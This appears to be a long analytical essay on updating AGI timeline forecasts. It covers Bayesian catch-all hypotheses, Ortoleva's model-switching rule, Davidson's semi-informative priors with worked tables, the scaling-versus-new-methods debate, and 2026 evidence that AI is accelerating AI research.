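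Updating a catch-all hypothesis is much harder than setting one up. Suppose an unfamiliar method appears that had a 1% chance under each of the two named hypotheses. Bayes' rule also requires the chance of such a method under the catch-all, but nobody can work out what an unknown theory predicts. The forecaster has to choose a number, and can get almost any result by doing so. Choosing 2% raises the catch-all from 20% to 33%, while choosing 20% raises it to 83%.

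Once someone has described the new possibility, a forecaster can give it its own probability. A natural approach is to take that probability from the catch-all and leave the relative odds of the older hypotheses unchanged. In the example, scaling and learning on the job would stay at three to five. Economists call this approach reverse Bayesianism. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues tested it in an experiment and found no systematic departures from it when the new situation still contained parts of the old one. The approach is less convincing when a discovery changes the reasons for believing the older hypotheses. If the new method also made on-the-job learning unnecessary, the forecaster should not keep those odds at three to five.

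It is unclear how large the catch-all should be. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even when the evidence they had supported those alternatives well. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of inheritance, including Darwin's. He concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Critics reply that far more scientists are searching now, with better methods. His argument may also apply less to engineering, because it is about fundamental theories, and an engineer can often make something work without the right theory of it.

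If Stanford is right, forecasters should be less sure of their timelines, but they shouldn't necessarily expect AGI sooner, because people can fail to imagine obstacles as well as methods. The people who predicted translating machines after seeing the perceptron didn't foresee how many problems remained. A larger catch-all should usually make both early and late dates more probable.

Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by estimating the chance that a new method will arrive, which doesn't require imagining the method itself. For example, they can use past cases to estimate how likely it is that something will double the pace of AI progress within five years. AI's leading methods have changed every few years, so a new one should not be a shock, even if nobody predicted how it would work. The limits for expected breakthroughs then apply to its arrival, and only its details are a surprise.

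### Replacing the whole model

People who meet a big enough surprise often start again instead of adjusting their old estimate. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) formalises this behaviour. In it, a person has several possible models of the world and a sense of how plausible each is, but uses only the most plausible. When news arrives, they check what probability their current model assigned to it. If that probability is above some threshold, they keep the model and apply Bayes' rule within it. Otherwise, they reconsider all the models in light of the news and switch to the one that is now most plausible.

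Suppose someone has two models of AI progress, a gradual one with a weight of 70% and a fast one with a weight of 30%, and a threshold of 5%. In the gradual model, a certain breakthrough has a 3% chance of happening this year, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, rising to 15% if the breakthrough happens. In the fast model, the breakthrough has a 30% chance, and AGI has a 40% chance, rising to 60% with the breakthrough.

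At first the person uses only the gradual model and says 10%. When the breakthrough happens, they reconsider both models, because its probability under the gradual model was 3%, which is below their threshold. Multiplying each model's weight by the breakthrough's probability under that model gives 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021 for the gradual model and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the fast one. The fast model is now about four times as plausible as the gradual one, so they switch to it and say 60%. A standard Bayesian would use both models throughout, weighted by plausibility. The table compares the two approaches and adds a case in which the breakthrough had a 6% chance under the gradual model.

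| Chance of AGI by 2035 | Ortoleva's rule | Averaging both models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 10% | 19% |
| After it, if the gradual model gave it a 6% chance | 15% | 46% |
| After it, if the gradual model gave it a 3% chance | 60% | 51% |

With the 6% figure, the person keeps the gradual model and updates much too little, while with the 3% figure they switch models and update too much. The Bayesian's answer is nearly the same for both figures. Under Ortoleva's rule, a small difference in how surprising the news was therefore determines whether the same person under-reacts or over-reacts.

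The rule has some support as a description of how people think. In Aina and Schneider's (2025) experiments, reported in *Weighting Models*, several models could explain the data, and the most common approach was to rely entirely on the one that fitted best. Many participants also became more certain whatever the data showed, which conservation of expected evidence rules out. In the working-paper version, Ortoleva (2010) gives reasons why someone might reasonably use one model at a time. Working out every model's predictions takes effort, and a complicated mixture may fit past data too closely and forecast badly.

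The economist Jonathan Weinstein is more critical, pointing out in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) that Ortoleva's assumptions place almost no restriction on what people believe after a surprise. With a suitable choice of initial weights, the theory can fit nearly any reaction, and the threshold can be almost as high as 100%, so it would be hard to find behaviour that proved the theory wrong.

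Weinstein also warns that some improbable event or other may be certain to happen. Any exact sequence of 100 coin tosses is extremely unlikely, so someone who abandoned their model after every unlikely sequence would abandon it every time. Similarly, someone who follows 100 unrelated AI results, each with a 3% chance of surprising them, has a 95% chance of at least one surprise. A single benchmark score outside the expected range is a poor reason to discard a forecasting model unless the forecaster had singled out that benchmark beforehand.

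The rule also doesn't cover breakthroughs that nobody had imagined. The person in the example could switch to the fast model because they already had it in mind. Ortoleva's theory covers possibilities that people had thought of and ignored, but it doesn't provide a way to find new ones.

Even so, Weinstein thinks it can be sensible to replace a model occasionally, because nobody can list every possibility in advance. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, and it then lands heads, tails, heads, tails for a very long time. Under Bayes' rule, they would grow ever more confident that the coin is fair and that the next toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, even though anyone watching would conclude that the tosses were alternating.

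Breaking Bayes' rule in this way can lead someone to accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Weinstein proves that this loss is at most the chance they initially gave to replacing their model, multiplied by the most they would ever stake. In the AGI example, the person saw a 3% chance of switching models, so if they never staked more than $1,000, the guaranteed loss would be at most $30. The inconsistency in their beliefs is correspondingly small, since their possible later estimates average 11% instead of 10%.

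The AI Futures Project faced this choice in November 2026, when METR's report pointed to a speed-up that the group's own model had rated very unlikely. The group kept the model runs that matched the speed-up and also looked for flaws in the model. Bayes' rule requires the first step of someone who trusts the model, while the second makes sense if the model probably left something out. The group had good reason to suspect its model because the surprise concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, which is central to its forecasts. A surprise of the same size on one of many minor benchmarks would have been a much weaker reason to rebuild the model.

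## How far does one breakthrough move the date if others are still needed?

Even without a detailed model of AI research, a forecaster can use the fact that people have been trying to build AGI for decades and have not succeeded. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, turned that fact into a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. Davidson deliberately ignored everything AI systems had achieved, so his model is a poor guide to the date, but it shows what a breakthrough has to change before the date moves much. He also extended the model to the case where AGI needs several separate advances.

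### Laplace's rule

Davidson began with a problem that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed about the sunrise. Imagine someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives a 100% chance that it will rise tomorrow, which is far too confident after two days. Laplace assumed instead that the sun has the same chance of rising each day, and that this unknown chance is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Bayes' rule then gives:

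chance of success on the next trial = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

After two sunrises the answer is 3/4, and after a thousand it is about 99.9%.

The rule also works for something that has never happened. Most people date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then is a trial, researchers had failed 64 times by the end of 2020, and their chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. Each further failure lowers the chance slightly, to 1/67 in 2022 and 1/68 in 2023. The chance of success at some point in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is about 20%.

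Davidson doesn't trust this answer, because the same rule gives researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected those figures in 1956. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

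### Adding a view of the difficulty

Laplace's rule amounts to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the first trial. Davidson calls these virtual successes and virtual failures. Adding virtual failures makes AGI look harder from the outset. With one virtual success and 99 virtual failures, the first-trial probability, which is the chance of AGI in the first year of serious effort, is 1/100.

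The fewer virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the more each failure lowers the estimated chance of AGI. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without AGI, the chance for the following year falls to 1/110 with ten virtual successes, 1/200 with one, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the fall to 1/200 the most reasonable.

With one virtual success, the whole model fits into a short formula. V is the number of virtual failures, which is one less than the inverse of the first-trial probability, and n is the number of real failures so far:

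chance of AGI within the next m years = m / (V + n + m)

The formula comes from multiplying the chances of failure in successive years, (V + n)/(V + n + 1), (V + n + 1)/(V + n + 2) and so on. Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (V + n)/(V + n + m) as the chance of no AGI. The formula also implies that, before anyone starts, there is an even chance of success within the first V years.

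Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with other technologies. Serious scientific fields have sometimes achieved very ambitious goals within a few decades, so he wanted at least a 5% chance of AGI in the first fifty years. But he counted only two past developments, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, that were as transformative as AGI would be, and he took this as evidence for a first-trial probability of at most 1/100. His best guess was 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

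That figure treats every year alike, although AI research has grown faster than most fields. Davidson explains in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary of the work, that a trial can instead be a 4% increase in research effort, a field's typical annual growth. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, or nearly three trials, which raises the estimate to 8%. A trial can also be a 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. If training computation grows about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models, one year contains nearly eight trials. Davidson's central estimate from computation was 15%, which also drew on comparisons with the human brain.

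Davidson weighted these approaches, kept some probability for AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. That estimate is now out of date. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. His model counts that period only as five more years of failure to build AGI, regardless of advances such as GPT-4 and reasoning models. He meant the estimate as a starting point that people would adjust for such evidence.

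### Restarting the clock

A breakthrough can change this model in two ways. It might begin a new era in which earlier failures are no longer very informative, so the count of failures should restart. Or it might show that AGI is easier than people thought, so the first-trial probability should rise. Someone who says deep learning changed everything could mean either, and the two changes have quite different effects on a forecast.

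Davidson considered restarting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to that of a human brain first became affordable. A forecaster could instead choose 2012, the year of AlexNet. The table applies the formula to the ten years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036.

| First-trial probability | Clock starts in 1956 | Clock starts in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
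| 1/20 | 10.1% | 23.3% |

At a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting the count in 2012 removes 56 failures but raises the estimate only from 5.6% to 8.1%, the same effect as a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Restarting in 2024, for reasoning models, would raise the estimate to 9.0%, and restarting today, with no failures at all, would raise it to 9.2%. Restarting can't raise it further, because most of the doubt about AGI existed before anyone tried to build it, and restarting doesn't remove that doubt. Keeping the 2012 start and raising the first-trial probability to 1/20 increases the estimate from 8.1% to 23%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 3.4.

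Restarting matters much more in the bottom row, where it more than doubles the estimate. If AGI looked easy in 1956, seventy years of failure are surprising, so discarding that evidence changes the estimate a lot. Davidson's results follow the same pattern. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised his estimate for 2036 from 12% to 19% when the first-trial probability was 1/50, but left it at 1.5% when the first-trial probability was 1/1000.

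Both changes need justification. A first-trial probability of 1/20 with a 2012 start means that, before seeing any results, the forecaster would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2031. Davidson thought a first-trial probability above 1/50 would be hard to defend. He based this on other technologies, though, and evidence from AI itself could outweigh it.

Restarting the clock after a breakthrough makes sense only if earlier failures are weak evidence about what will happen next. This is plausible for AlexNet in 2012, since earlier researchers had far less computing power and mostly used other methods. But someone who restarted the clock after the perceptron, expert systems, AlexNet and reasoning models would never learn from past failures.

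### Several independent steps

The simple model treats AGI as a single achievement. Davidson also considered that it might require several steps, which he calls conjuncts. These could be abilities, such as planning and social skills, or breakthroughs that make those abilities possible. If the steps are independent, so that learning how hard one is doesn't change our estimates for the others, the chance of completing them all is the product of their separate chances.

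In an appendix, he worked out what this implies if a known number of steps remain. For each step, he assumed Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, a 1956 start and no success by the end of 2020.

| Steps left | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 14% |

If three steps remain, completing one makes AGI by 2036 five times as likely, but the chance is still only 4%. The chance of AGI by 2120 becomes 1.7 times as high, a rise of fifteen percentage points. On the same assumptions, the median arrival date is about 250 years after 2020 with three steps remaining, 157 years with two and 65 years with one.

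Those dates shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend so much on the assumption that the steps are independent. To show "how aggressive the assumption of independence is", Davidson points out that the table would be the same if AGI had originally required 1,000 steps and researchers had already completed 997. Despite those successes, the calculation would still treat the last three as hard, because each had gone unsolved since 1956.

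Researchers may also have begun working on the remaining steps only recently, since they often can't start on one problem before solving another. Davidson mentions this case but did not model it, though the formula suggests it matters a great deal. If people have tried a step for five years without success, Laplace's rule gives them a 62.5% chance of completing it in the next ten. The chance of completing all three of three such steps would be 24%. But the rule assumes a first-trial probability of 1/2, which is probably as over-optimistic for each step as it is for AGI.

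The low figures in the table come from knowing that several steps are unfinished, not just from assuming that AGI requires many steps. When Davidson assumed 100 steps but left open how many researchers had completed, he got a 6.9% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 4.2% for a single step. In both cases he set the difficulty so that AGI had the same chance of arriving within a century of 1956. Requiring many steps makes success in the early decades less likely, which leaves more of that chance for later. And if nobody knows how many steps researchers have completed, there might be only one left.

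A breakthrough also raises the estimate less when the forecaster doesn't know how many steps are left. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that one, two or three steps remain. Averaging the first three rows of the table gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Researchers then complete a step, and AGI does not follow, so there must have been at least two steps left. Three is now more likely than two, by odds of three to two, because with more unfinished steps there were more chances for one of them to succeed. The forecaster should now give a 40% chance that one step remains and a 60% chance that two do, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 about 10%. The breakthrough has raised the estimate by only a quarter, whereas it would have multiplied it by five if the forecaster had known the number of steps.

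### When one step tells us about the others

In practice, the steps probably have something in common. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the remaining steps are either all easy, with a 50% chance each of being complete within a decade, or all hard, with a 5% chance each, and considers these two cases equally likely. The chance of completing every step within a decade is then:

with three steps left: ½ × 0.5³ + ½ × 0.05³ = 6.3%

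with two steps left: ½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.05² = 12.6%

The second figure leaves out what the forecaster learned from the breakthrough. Success within a decade was ten times as likely if the steps are easy than if they are hard, so the odds that they are easy rise from even to ten to one, a probability of 91%. This update raises the chance of completing the other two steps in a decade to 22.8%. Having fewer steps left doubles the estimate, and learning that the steps are probably easy nearly doubles it again.

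If the steps were instead independent, each with the same average chance of 27.5% per decade, the chance of completing them all would be 2.1% with three left and 7.6% with two. The estimate rises by a factor of 3.6 (1 divided by 0.275) in both examples, the most that a breakthrough with a 27.5% chance can raise it. Shared difficulty makes AGI about three times as likely both before and after the breakthrough. So a forecaster whose original estimate already allowed for the steps being alike should not add a bonus for this when one succeeds.

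Such a forecaster must also react more strongly to failure. If a decade passes and researchers complete none of the three steps, the chance that the steps are easy falls from 50% to 13%. The chance of completing all three in the following decade falls from 6.3% to 1.6%.

There is good evidence that some steps are alike. Deep learning worked in one field after another, and researchers can apply more computing power to nearly any problem. But people tend to solve the easiest problems first, so a solved step probably makes the remaining ones look easier than they are. The similarity may also hold only within groups of steps. Reasoning training has helped most where a computer can check the answer, so a success in mathematics is stronger evidence about programming than about tasks that require judgement. Davidson notes that even if most steps are closely related, two roughly independent ones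 are enough to make a multi-step model better than a single-step one.

### Is a constant chance realistic?

All these calculations assume that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, which is clearly false for most inventions. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however many people tried. In the early nineteenth century, Humphry Davy could make electric light, but only briefly and at great expense. When Thomas Edison later tested thousands of filament materials, his search resembled a series of similar trials. The chance of success had been zero for most of history and had risen as other inventors solved earlier problems.

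Davidson replies mainly that a forecaster can either start the model later, once success has become possible, or use a model in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. In his ten-step version, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low and overtakes the simple model's after about fifty years. From then on, the two models differ by less than a factor of two. He concludes that the inputs matter more than the form of the model, though he tested only a few alternatives and calls the argument inconclusive. He discusses the objection further in his reply to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

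This defence works for someone who knows only that AGI has not arrived. It is much weaker after a breakthrough, because the models agree only while the forecaster has no idea how many steps are left. Another reviewer raised the related problem that, if AGI requires three breakthroughs in sequence, the forecaster has to recalculate the inputs after each one. The reviewer thought the report paid too little attention to this.

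The same reviewer objected to combining many models into a single probability, because this hides how little confidence anyone should have in the result. Davidson agreed that the choice matters and gave an example. Suppose four of five equally plausible models imply that AGI is far off, while the fifth implies that it is near and that preparing for it would be very valuable. Someone who averages the models might decide not to prepare, while someone who wants to avoid the worst regret would prepare. A breakthrough that makes a model with an early date more credible could therefore change what people should do, even if it barely changes the average.

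The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) criticizes papers that make readers dig for the key assumptions. This is a fair criticism of Davidson's report, which has many inputs. Its table of remaining steps, for example, uses a first-trial probability of 1/2, which Davidson elsewhere rejects as much too high, so the table's 20% is not comparable with his central estimate of 8%. Even Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a careful guide to the model, gives his preferred first-trial probability as 4% instead of 1/300. Using 4% would raise the estimate for 2036 from about 4% to 15%.

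### Can anyone count the steps?

Davidson avoided claims about how much of the work researchers had finished, partly because such judgements are unreliable. Forecasters disagree about which steps remain, and their estimates depend heavily on how finely they divide the work. If a forecaster splits one hard problem into three, gives each a 20% chance of being solved and multiplies the chances, the result is 0.8%, even if one good idea would solve all three.

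A list of required steps can also leave out other routes to AGI. Suppose two steps remain on the expected route and have a 4% chance of both being complete by some date. If an unrelated route has a 5% chance of working by then, the total chance of AGI by that date is 8.8%. A breakthrough on the expected route would change that total less than it would if that route were the only one. Davidson left alternative routes for later work.

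The hardest problem may be that people often identify a step only after someone has completed it. Nobody in 1956 could have put the transformer on a list of what AGI needed. When a new method succeeds and commentators call it a missing piece, an estimate of three remaining pieces seems to drop to two, even if the method wasn't one of those three. The list can also grow as researchers discover new obstacles, as they did after the perceptron.

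Writing the list down in advance makes it easier to tell whether a breakthrough has shortened it. If a forecaster who started at 6.3% in the example above is only 50% sure that the solved problem was one of the three steps, they should move to about 14.5%, halfway between 6.3% and 22.8%. This assumes that solving a problem outside the list wouldn't change their estimates for the steps on it. If the same method looks likely to help with those steps too, their forecast should be somewhat higher.

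## How much should deep learning's success count, and what would the next breakthrough add?

Forecasters who disagree about the remaining steps to AGI often disagree about how much deep learning has already shown. Some expect it to reach AGI with more computing power and ordinary refinements. Others think AGI needs a new method. The economist Robin Hanson has compared the excitement about deep learning to earlier AI booms that faded.

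Part of the disagreement is about words. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's large transformers, even with reward-based tuning and longer thinking, are not enough for human-level AGI. But the missing ingredients they list, such as better working memory and the ability to keep learning after training, are ones many researchers are already working on. They call these "evolutions" of the current approach and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture. Someone who expects AGI to come from evolutions could fairly say either that deep learning is enough or that it needs new methods.

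### The case that existing methods are enough

Sarma and colleagues use Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as their example of someone who expects scaling to lead to AGI. In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". At Davos in January 2026 he predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He expects this because AI systems that are good at coding and research help build their successors.

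AI's progress in mathematics has roughly matched Amodei's prediction, and METR has found AI speeding up research at his own company. Progress in other work, such as running a café or designing AI evaluations, lags well behind. His first prediction also commits him to little, because "could come as early as 2026" remains true even if nothing comes in 2026. The Davos prediction is firmer and will be wrong if no such models exist by January 2028.

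It is less clear whether recent gains came from existing methods. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in August 2025, thought that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was bringing weaker returns than before. He suspected that GPT-5's pretrained model was not much better than those of its predecessors. Progress continued because companies scaled up reinforcement learning instead. This supports Amodei if reinforcement learning counts as an existing method, which is reasonable because it is decades old. It also shows that returns from one method were weakening when another took over.

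Kwa's forecasting model for METR depends on this happening again, but not on any particular method. He thinks any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or three things happen together: growth in computation and staff slows around 2030, no new architecture appears, and companies find nothing else worth scaling.

### The case for new methods

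Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. He proposes a system that learns by observing the world and predicting its abstract features instead of the next word. That system is also a neural network, so he objects to language models, not to deep learning. In October 2024 he said human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and might take much longer.

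Some of his specific claims have failed. In a January 2022 interview he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023. He also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays on course is:

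(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1%, this is 37% after 100 words and 0.004% after 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice an error and go back, and agents run tests and fix what fails. Models can work through tasks that take people many hours, which they couldn't do if one mistake per hundred words ruined the result. A defender of LeCun could reply that errors are unusually easy to catch in programming and mathematics, and much harder to catch in robotics or management.

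The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Three months later he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of these five things by the end of 2029: follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check. AI has made a lot of progress on the last two, but cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen still looks far off. Genewein and colleagues mention a project that used AI to translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, though a program of that size is almost certain to contain bugs.

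Marcus replied in 2025 that o3 supports his view, because it works partly by running ordinary computer programs. He has a point, and systems that write proofs in Lean fit his description even better. But if every neural network that uses a computer counts as a hybrid, his view no longer implies that the leading companies will get stuck.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is harder to classify. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and people often quote it in support of scaling language models. Yet in a September 2025 interview he argued that these models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that they cannot learn on the job. Training has since moved partly in his direction. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of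 training, often built on artificial tasks with rewards, have started to overtake pretraining as the largest use of computation. But the model's parameters still stay fixed once training ends. Agents have become useful without learning on the job, but Sutton's claim was about what AI needs to match people, and that question remained unsettled in 2026.

More of the usual benchmark results won't settle it either, because both sides expect scores to keep rising. Sarma and colleagues suggest checking whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more improve on tasks unlike anything in their training.

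### Hanson's comparison with earlier booms

Hanson left graduate school in 1984 to work on AI, during the excitement about expert systems. In 2012 he described asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way and saw no acceleration. At that pace, covering the full distance would take two to four centuries. His December 2016 blog post *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* argued that most firms excited by deep learning would gain more from applying simple statistics to well-organised data.

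The bust has not come. Ten years later, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has passed an annual rate of $100 billion, far more than expert systems ever earned. Hanson's survey method would also have missed the change, because it assumes that each subfield continues at its old pace. That assumption fails when a single method speeds up vision, speech, translation and programming together. He has been closer to right about the wider economy, where AI had not greatly affected output or employment by late 2026.

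Even taken at face value, the earlier booms are weak evidence that deep learning will fall short of AGI. If the booms of the 1950s and 1960s and of the 1980s count as two failures, Laplace's rule gives the third a one in four chance of leading to AGI. That figure is probably too high, because the rule starts from even odds, but two failures cannot justify near certainty that the third boom will fail. The comparison is more useful as a reason to ask what deep learning can do that expert systems could not.

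### When does a success count for more?

One reason to give weight to deep learning's success is that the method works across many tasks. Expert systems stayed within narrow fields, whereas similar neural networks learned to recognise images, translate, play Go and predict the shapes of proteins.

One hypothesis is that a single learning method can handle most cognitive work, and another is that each field needs its own. Suppose a method that works in one field has a 70% chance of working in the next under the first hypothesis and a 30% chance under the second. Each new success then has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favor of the first, and four successes together have a ratio of about 30. If the four fields are only two kinds of problem, the ratio is about five. It shrinks further if researchers tried the method in twenty fields and we heard only about the four where it worked.

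Even strong evidence that a method is general may shift a timeline only modestly. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance if one method can handle most cognitive work and a 10% chance if it can't. If they start out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, their overall chance is 20%. After the four successes, they are 97% sure the method is general, but their chance of AGI by 2035 rises only to 29%. More evidence of generality could never raise it above 30%, because a general method might still need more computation, data or time than anyone has before 2035.

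Success also counts for more when a method improves predictably with resources. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that a language model's prediction error fell by about 3% each time the computation doubled, over a very wide range. Such a regular curve makes it less likely that a result was a fluke, and it lets forecasters estimate what spending ten times as much would achieve. Forecasters should update mainly when they first learn of the curve. A new model that fits it should not change their forecast much, since they already expected it. The curve describes prediction error, and how that relates to useful abilities is much less certain.

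Finally, it matters whether critics named the obstacle beforehand. LeCun's claim about the table was helpful because it committed him to a result his opponents did not expect. When a model passed, nobody had to guess how likely his view had made that result.

### What do trend forecasts already include?

Most trend-based forecasts implicitly include a steady supply of new methods. Kwa assumes that AI software becomes five times as efficient each year and that computation grows 2.6-fold, so effective computation grows 13-fold. His median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is in 2032. Some of the fivefold efficiency gain will come from methods that make headlines.

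A new method that brought a tenfold gain in efficiency would be worth about eleven months of progress at the 13-fold rate if it came on top of all the other improvements expected that year. If it were the year's only improvement, it would put software only about three months ahead of the forecast, because a fivefold improvement was already expected. Moving the date by eleven months in that case would count most of the gain twice.

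By this measure, even an unexpected breakthrough as large as the transformer would have a limited effect. The transformer's estimated gain over its predecessor at 2023 scales is 350-fold, which is worth a little over two years. These figures leave out any effect the method has on the pace of later research, which could matter more than the gain itself.

Forecasters can estimate roughly how often such advances occur. Gundlach and colleagues traced the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 and found that the transformer was by far the largest single contributor. If it was the only advance of its size in the fifteen years from 2012 to 2026, Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance of another in the next year and a 43% chance within five years. If reasoning training counts as a second, the chances rise to 18% and 58%. The estimated tenfold gain from reasoning training is well below the transformer's, but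 the transformer's advantage was only about eightfold in small models. With only one or two examples, forecasters can say nothing more precise than that another such advance before 2032 would be unsurprising.

Stagnation should count against short timelines in the same way. If software efficiency only doubled in a year, Kwa's 13-fold growth would drop to about fivefold, and the year would bring roughly 64% of the expected progress. One such year would delay a target by about four months. If the slower pace continued, a target expected in six years would take more than nine. A lack of new methods can be hard to notice for a while, because companies can keep improving results by spending more on the old ones.

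### Is AI speeding up the search for new methods?

If AI now does much of the work of AI research, new methods may arrive faster than before. The most direct evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test results, computation, staffing and AI use.

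METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

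The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it, which is plausible at 1.9 but hard to defend at 1.4. In September, Amodei called for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

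In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. People chose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of all research that AI can do. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title (2026) noted that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

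Kwa's model shows why automating many tasks might speed up research only a little. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest, then:

research output ∝ (human labour ÷ (1 − f))^α × computation^ζ

In this model, automating 46% of tasks lets the same people do 1.85 times as much work. But researchers also need computers to run experiments, so α is only about 0.1 to 0.35 and output rises by just 6% to 24%. To speed up research by the factor of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's report, AI would have to automate at least 78% of tasks, starting from none. Either AI was doing most of the work at Anthropic by October, or it was helping in a way the formula omits, or 1.7 is too high.

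One such way is to choose better experiments, so that each hour of computation produces more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight new AI research problems. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt had forty hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The experimenters recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt as the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the computing time has a compute multiplier of two.

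The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Jaffe and Sherburn put the newer rate into the AI Futures Project's model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation.

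Their other measure, the quality of the models' final results regardless of the computation used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The two measures may differ because results improve slowly near the end of an attempt, so a model that ends slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's score many hours earlier. The tasks came with a quick, reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

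The important question for timelines is whether AI invents methods or only tunes them. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 submissions by AI systems and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. The human experts produced no inventions either, and mostly combined known techniques, as the better models did. Forty hours on one chip is evidently not enough to tell whether AI could invent a method as important as the transformer. The result therefore seems to give only limited support to a claim that Sarma and colleagues describe, that current systems may be unable to invent the methods that would replace them.

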